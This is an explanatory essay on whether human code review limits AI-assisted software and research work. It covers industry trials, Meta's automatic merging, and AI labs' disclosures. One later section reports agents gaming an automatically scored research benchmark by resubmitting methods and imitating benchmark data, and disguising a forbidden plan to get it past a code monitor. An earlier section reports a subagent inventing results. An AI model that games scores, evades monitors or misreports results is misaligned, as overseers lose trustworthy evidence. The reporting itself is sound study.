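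Whether an AI tool slows code review can depend on who sees its output. In late 2024, Meta ran two randomized trials of a tool that turns a human reviewer's comment into a suggested fix. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, report that changes spent 5.5% longer in review when reviewers could see the fixes, because reviewers were checking them even though they were meant for authors. In the second trial, Meta collapsed the fixes on reviewers' screens, and the delay was no longer measurable. In the earlier example, moving the five minutes of checking from the reviewer to the author would similarly raise the reviewer's capacity from 14.4 changes a week to 18.

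### Jellyfish's test with 18 engineers

Jellyfish, the analytics company whose customers Chen and Stratton studied, says its own engineers doubled their output after it switched on Cursor's review tool, Bugbot. It compared 18 engineers over 43 working days before and after June 2025 and found that pull requests per engineer rose from 11.4 to 23.9.

The average pull request also shrank from 1,481 lines to 268. Multiplying average size by the number of pull requests per engineer gives about 16,900 changed lines per engineer before and 6,400 after. The simplest explanation, which Jellyfish also gives, is that engineers split their work into smaller pull requests, though they may have written less padding. Smaller pull requests may well be easier to review, but then the number of pull requests doesn't show how much more work reviewers handled. The size figures are also doubtful, because Jellyfish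 gives the same two numbers for a later comparison between users and non-users.

Smaller pull requests could also explain the apparent improvement in quality. The share that reviewers sent back for changes fell from 4.9% to 3.0%, but the number sent back rose from about ten to 13. If an engineer splits one flawed change into five pull requests, a reviewer may need to send back only one of them. Bug reports fell from 2.7 to 2.2 per engineer, or from about 49 to 40 in total, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

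Nine months later, the 18 engineers still opened twice as many pull requests as 54 colleagues without Bugbot, but their pull requests took a median of 17.8 hours to complete, compared with 5.5 hours for their colleagues'. Jellyfish thinks the engineers' pull requests were competing for human reviewers' attention. If so, Bugbot had not removed the shortage of reviewers. The test was not randomized, and coding tools were improving quickly at the time. Better evidence of added capacity would be reviewers handling more changed lines in the same number of hours without letting more faults through.

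### How often developers adopt AI suggestions

To see what reviewers get for the time they spend on AI comments, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Each began with a comment on a particular piece of code. Some comments included replacement code that the author could adopt directly:

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
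|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Number adopted (calculated) | About 14,500 | About 14,600 |
| Suggestions per adopted one (calculated) | 1.8 | 6.0 |

Developers adopted about as many suggestions from AI reviewers as from people, but they had to consider six AI suggestions for each one they used. Whether AI review saves time depends on how quickly they can dismiss the other five. It takes a second to reject a remark about a variable name, but a warning about a rare timing error may take half an hour to disprove.

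The adoption rate understates how often the AI found a real problem. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that received a reply. In 24.0% of cases, the developer had fixed the code another way. In a further 11.2%, the developer claimed a fix for which the researchers found no matching change. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% and unnecessary in 16.4%. Most conversations that an AI started got no reply, so these percentages may not apply to them.

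AI and human reviewers also comment on different things. More than 95% of AI comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. When people reviewed code by other people, 31% of their comments asked for an explanation, such as why the author had removed something. Another 4 to 6% shared project knowledge, and developers adopted 75.8% of the code suggestions of this kind. An AI reviewer can therefore take over some of a colleague's work, but probably much less of the work that depends on knowing why the code exists.

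### Cleaning up and sorting changes first

Reviewers save more time if they never see the faulty version. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming puzzles, then review the solutions. The reviewing model could read the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to return a final program, which the researchers checked with hidden tests. The table shows the share of programs that passed.

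| Model that wrote the draft | No review | Claude reviewed | Codex reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of Codex's programs and broke five. Codex repaired three of Claude's and broke 13, so a second opinion can do harm.

Suppose a person reads every program after any AI review and sends back the faulty ones, and a corrected program is as likely to fail as a first draft. To accept 100 programs written by Codex, the person would need about 140 readings without an AI review and about 111 with Claude's. Claude's review would let the same person accept about 25% more programs while reading each one just as carefully. But 100 programs written by Claude would need only 109 readings, and each draft costs $0.23, compared with $0.44 for a Codex draft that Claude reviewed. Where a better model is available,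 it may make more sense to have it write the code than review it. Xiang and colleagues used self-contained puzzles with complete descriptions, so the gain from review could be smaller in an old codebase with unwritten rules.

AI can also sort changes without altering them. Osmani has Claude Code or Codex mark which pull requests in an incoming batch look safe, which need more work and which are risky. He spends a few minutes confirming the safe ones, reads the risky ones carefully and decides himself what to merge. This directs his attention to where it may matter most, but he doesn't report how many faults were in the changes the AI marked as safe.

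### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer is most useful when it catches faults that others miss. If it misses 30% of faults and a human reviewer misses 20%, only 6% get past both, provided their misses are unrelated. If the human misses only faults that the AI also misses, 20% still get through, so the AI adds no protection. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family are likely to miss the same faults because they learned from similar data. Without a separate description of what the code should do, the reviewer can only check whether the code is consistent with itself.

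In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), researchers had models modernize old code and then judge whether it still behaved the same way. In 262 cases the new code behaved differently, and the model that wrote it approved it in 83 of them (31.7%). Five models missed almost none of their own mistakes, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. A model's error rate when writing code did not predict how well it checked itself, so a company would have to test the particular model it uses.

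Switching to another company's model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 33% on questions with four possible answers. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so using a more accurate model may not give a better second opinion.

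Review tools seem to differ in what they comment on. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four of them on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4% of those places were each flagged by only one tool. That suggests each tool finds things the others miss, but it could also mean many of the comments were about trivial or imaginary problems. Someone who ran all four would have to deal with almost five comments per pull request.

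AI tools often review their own code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI reviewed an AI's code, and in 94% of them the same product wrote and reviewed the code.

Human reviewers can lose their independence too if they read the AI's comments first, which makes them a weaker second check. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, people who worked without AI commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's reviews. The researchers recommend reading the code before the AI's comments. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), however, reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to have the AI's review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code.

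### Approving changes without a human at Meta

A tool saves the most reviewing time when nobody has to read the change. At Meta, a system called RADAR approves and merges some changes by itself. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that developers were submitting 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, while the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

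RADAR first checks where a change came from. For an engineer's own change, the author must have enough experience and responsibility for the code, and the change must stay out of excluded areas such as code subject to financial-reporting rules. For a change from Meta's AI tool that carries out routine maintenance from prepared instructions, the set of instructions must have a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reverts.

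A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, an engineer's change must be among the safest 5%, but the limit can be 50% for changes made from AI instructions with a good record. Next, a language model reviews the code and can accept the change only if every edit belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or security problem disqualifies the change. Changes that pass also go through automated validation before they merge.

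RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers later reverted these changes a third as often as others, and they caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR handles only changes that Meta expects to be safe, so they should cause fewer problems whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged changes would then cause incidents about a fourteenth as often as the flagged ones, even if both were reviewed the same way. A fairer test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

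RADAR clearly lets Meta accept more changes, but how much reviewing time it frees for the rest is less certain. Low-risk changes are usually quick to review. If 40% of changes merge automatically but used to take only 10% of reviewers' hours, reviewers can handle just 11% more of the remaining changes. Some of the 331,000 merges also may not have replaced a human review, since engineers might never have requested those routine edits if a colleague had to read each one.

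### Whether to require a human

StrongDM tells people not to review its agents' code, while guidelines from Debian and OWASP require a human to review every pull request. One argument for a rule like StrongDM's is that mandatory human review achieves little once there is too much code to read. An agent can write 500 lines in five seconds, and an engineer may need 30 minutes to review them carefully. Thoughtworks' *The code review is dead... long live the code review* argues that overloaded reviewers then approve changes superficially or quibble about style. The consultancy would instead put the effort into tests that engineers define before the agent starts, strict limits on what the code can do, and sessions in which senior and junior engineers work with the AI together.

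Thoughtworks offers no data, and its alternative also takes time. Two engineers who spend an hour with an agent use four times as much working time as one who reviews the result for 30 minutes. The extra time could still be worthwhile if the junior engineer learns from it and the code needs fewer corrections.

Osmani gives the example of Kun Chen, who works alone, merges about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans for his agents and has built an automated check that every change must pass. He has no colleagues who need to learn the code from reviews, and he doesn't have to maintain a ten-year-old system full of forgotten special cases.

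The case for requiring a human reviewer is stronger when many people depend on the software. Debian's code, for example, runs on the computers of people who had no say in how carefully anyone checked it. Tests and AI reviewers can check the requirements somebody wrote down, but they rarely reveal one everybody forgot. Somebody also has to answer for a failure, which a model can't do.

Still, requiring approval doesn't guarantee careful reading, as the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company suggest. Osmani recommends deciding how to review each change by its risk. A configuration change might need only an automatic check and a quick look, while a change to the payment system would need tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a human who knows that system.

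One company in Chen and Stratton's interviews required senior approval for all AI-generated code. If ten reviewers can each handle five changes a day but only three of them are senior, such a rule lowers the limit for AI-written changes from 50 a day to 15. The company could raise that limit by using a risk model to send the seniors only the riskiest changes. But if the model catches 60% of the changes that cause incidents, the other 40% would merge without senior review.

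## Checking research code written by AI

The studies of review queues in the preceding sections all concern software that people keep using. A company that develops AI models also writes a lot of code to answer research questions, such as whether a new training method works, and people use the results to decide what to do next.

### How research code differs

A researcher may run a script once, copy one number into a chart and never open the file again. Nobody has to merge the script, so there may be no pull request and no reviewer to wait for. If anyone checks the work, it is often later, when colleagues discuss the chart or a conference considers the paper, and those people usually see the conclusion without the code. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells its reviewers to examine a paper's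 core arguments but not to verify every line.

Errors are also harder to notice. If the discount-code fix had been wrong, a customer would eventually have complained. A faulty experiment may show a model answering 79% of questions correctly when the true figure is 70%, and both numbers look reasonable. Errors that make a good idea look bad are probably the hardest to find, because the researcher drops the idea and nobody tries to build on it.

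Besides reading the code, somebody has to check whether the comparison is fair, whether there are enough data and whether the conclusion follows from the results. An engineer who knows every file may not be able to judge this, so the scarce reviewers are often those who know the research topic.

Some research code is used beyond a single experiment. Many experiments may share the same programs for training models and scoring their answers, and teams can review changes to those programs much as they review product code. The findings from companies probably apply best to this shared code, where one bug can distort every experiment that uses it.

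### A false result from code that works

Suppose a team wants to know whether posts from public web forums make a model better at answering medical questions. An agent writes code that downloads the posts, trains the model with and without them, and tests both versions on 2,000 questions that should not be in either version's training data. The model answers 1,400 questions correctly (70%) without the posts and 1,580 (79%) with them.

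But forum users had discussed 600 of the test questions and their answers. The second version gets all 600 right from memory, and 70% (980) of the other 1,400. On questions it hasn't seen, it is no better than the first version. Researchers call this mistake leakage, because test data have leaked into the training data.

The automated tests check that the posts load, that no answer is blank and that no line in the training data is identical to a test question. The last check passes because the forum users had reworded the questions a little. Running the experiment again gives the same nine-point gain, which is far too large to be chance. A reviewer who looks only at the changed lines sees code that does what the description says.

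To find the mistake, somebody has to ask where the test questions came from and who else might have seen them. The team can then easily check by scoring only the 1,400 new questions, which makes the gain disappear. An AI reviewer might well suggest searching for reworded copies, because leakage is a familiar problem, but it would have more trouble with a fault specific to these questions.

Such checks take more of a researcher's time when agents make experiments easier to run. A researcher who runs five experiments a month can spend two hours questioning each one, or ten hours a month in all. If agents let her run 40, the same checks would take 80 hours a month, about half her working time. The problem wouldn't show up as a queue of pull requests. She would probably just look less closely at results that matched her expectations.

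### What AI laboratories disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how AI contributes to their own work. The figures are self-reported, and both companies sell coding agents. Most of the figures describe who does the work or how much of it there is, and few concern review:

| Company | Figure | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged as of May 2026 | Authorship |
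| Anthropic | The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Amount of code |
| Anthropic | Automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai | Review of product code |
| OpenAI | Agents worked 3.1 workdays for each human workday by mid-August 2026 | Amount of agent work |
| OpenAI | More than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention | Supervision during the work |

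Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, credits Claude with 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and the other 20% includes files that no person wrote by hand. Its leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. That higher estimate covers research code but doesn't show whether anyone checked it.

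If people still read every merged line and shared the work equally, each engineer would now have to read eight times as much as in 2024. Anthropic doesn't give the share that people read. It says an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. The one-third figure is the share of bugs behind past incidents that this reviewer would have caught when applied to past changes. Because the original engineers and their checks had missed those bugs, the tool would have added some protection. But it would have missed the other two-thirds, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms engineers would have had to dismiss. The incidents happened in a product with many users, where serious faults get noticed.

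Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck as more code moves around the company, and it attributes this to Amdahl's law. This agrees with what Fiona Fung said about the Claude Code team, but Anthropic gives no figures for waiting times, backlogs or the number of reviewers.

Anthropic's estimates of its overall gain are much lower than eightfold. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent reported about four times as much output as without AI, and the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company estimated in its August risk report that its research was moving significantly faster than without AI, but not yet twice as fast. The estimated gain is largest for code and smallest for research progress, as the weak-link model predicts. Review may be one reason, but wordier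 code or a shortage of computing power for experiments would produce a similar gap.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's research organization, including people who build its infrastructure. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. A researcher may correct an agent's course without ever examining the finished work, so the figure doesn't measure review, but it does show that longer tasks still take up human attention.

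With 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, researchers who did nothing but check agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work, and those who spent a quarter of their day on it would have about five. That may be plenty for checking an agent that is watching a training run, but not one that has designed an experiment. Agents have also freed some people's time. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now come to the office hours where several teams help with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

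Neither company publishes how long research code waits for review, how much of it a person reads, or how many results later turn out to be wrong. That leaves no research data comparable to Chen and Stratton's firm-level results, so the evidence for a review bottleneck in research is more indirect.

### Finished engineering, rejected research

Some of that evidence comes from experts who graded complete research projects by agents. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in the character of the data reaching a certain kind of model. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional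 computing credits. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. People fixed a bug in the software around the model, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

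The problem lay in what the agents chose to test and what they concluded. They relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. In the second project, the agent tried a few possible warning signals, found that none worked and concluded that the model contained no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". An ordinary code reviewer would have found little to object to, because the code ran and the numbers were reproducible.

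Automated review was better at correcting misreported results than flawed study designs. In five cases, a secondary agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it each time. AI reviewers also raised many of the experts' main objections to the papers, including the hand-picked data. But they listed these among many minor complaints, and the agents couldn't tell which ones mattered. They added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the flawed designs. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were poor, so it is unclear whether it would have accepted a good one.

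Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each one needed an expert on the question and days of grading. If grading takes two working days, an expert who did nothing else could grade two or three papers a week, about what two such agents can produce. A laboratory that wanted this scrutiny for every agent project would soon run out of experts.

Conferences offer quicker reviews, but less reliable ones. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Submissions have since grown so much that many papers go to reviewers without the right expertise. Research therefore also has a shortage of reviewers, though for papers rather than code, and it began before agents could write papers.

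Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw similar weaknesses, although this agent used some real-world data. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

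### Research that a computer can score

Opus 4.8 did much better in a study that gave it a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. An agent proposes a training method, applies it to a small model for about half an hour and sends the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The program uses three to five benchmarks for each kind of behaviour and calculates, for each one:

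share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (best possible score − old score)

The agent tries to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes half of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting one benchmark. The program also disqualifies any method that clearly makes the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

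For all ten kinds of behaviour, the top-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark, which the agents never saw. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the ten, and in each case the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

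Automatic scoring reduces how much people have to check for each experiment. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and a person would need about 800 hours to read them all at half an hour each. With scores, people can check the benchmarks thoroughly at the start and then read, say, the three best methods for each kind of behaviour, which takes 15 hours. Running ten times as many experiments would add almost no checking, as long as the scores measure what people care about.

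Chen and colleagues also had an AI monitor read the code for each method before it ran. The monitor rejected code that used any benchmark data, and the operating system blocked the agents' access to the unseen benchmark. Both measures guard against the kind of leakage in the forum example. Each agent also had to describe its method in a short paper before it knew the result, and a second monitor compared the paper with the code. People could then read what an agent had tried instead of working it out from the code, and the agent couldn't invent a new rationale afterwards.

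Both studies used Opus 4.8, but their tasks differed in more than automatic scoring. Half-hour experiments let the agents in the study with automatic scoring try many ideas and drop the bad ones. The agents in the other study gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Being able to test ideas quickly may have helped as much as the automatic scoring did.

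### Where automatic scores mislead

The highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. If 150 methods are equally good and chance moves each score up or down by about two points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about five points too high. The monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score. One such rerun reached the top three for its task. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden because a benchmark that isn't used to choose the winner gives a fairer estimate of the winner's performance.

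The other cheating included training data that imitated a benchmark and attempts to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of these reached the top three. But the 2.4% that the monitors caught is a minimum, and the same model, Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating. If it has a blind spot, all three steps may share it. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the checks might work less well against agents that were.

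Even a high score earned without cheating may not measure what people want. Anthropic gave agents the problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one's training. The agents had to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when it trains on correct answers, and their score was the share they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 combined hours of work. The score was accurate for that task, but someone still had to check whether the result applied elsewhere, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

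Many research questions have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* argues that AI-run research on making AI safe could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents detect. Developers would then trust a system they should not. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to problems measurable with public benchmarks or automated audits. For everything else, a person has to judge each result, so the amount of checking again grows with the number of experiments.

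### Human checking in models of AI progress

Economists have begun to model whether AI research could speed itself up, and human work is one of the things that could hold it back. In the basic version by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Progress then accelerates without any additional people or computers if

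ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ is the rate at which they improve, and C is AI capability. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity rises when the second rises by 1%. The first term represents the effect of past discoveries on how hard new ones are to make.

If there were too few people to check results, more capable AI would add fewer usable discoveries, which would reduce the elasticity ε(Ȧ, C). Cunningham and colleagues expect this elasticity to fall if agents can do only some parts of research. In their models, human labour is a single input that includes checking, so the models can't show how much of the limit comes from review. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* does name human review among the limits that can take hold as the volume of AI-generated research grows. It adds that people can stay heavily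 involved without breaking the self-improvement loop if they evaluate and use AI's contributions efficiently.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose". The 9% comes from the speed-ups that AI engineers report, so it is too high if engineers think mainly of writing code and forget the extra time they spend checking it.

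The economists expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Improvements to a model's speed are easy to check because a computer can time the program and compare its answers. A new model design is harder to judge. In Anthropic's standard speed-up test, Claude has to make code that trains a small model run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about three times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times.

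Amdahl's law limits the gains from improving only part of a process. If the steps that are easy to check use half of the compute needed to train a model, improving them can at most double training efficiency until someone also improves the steps that are hard to check.
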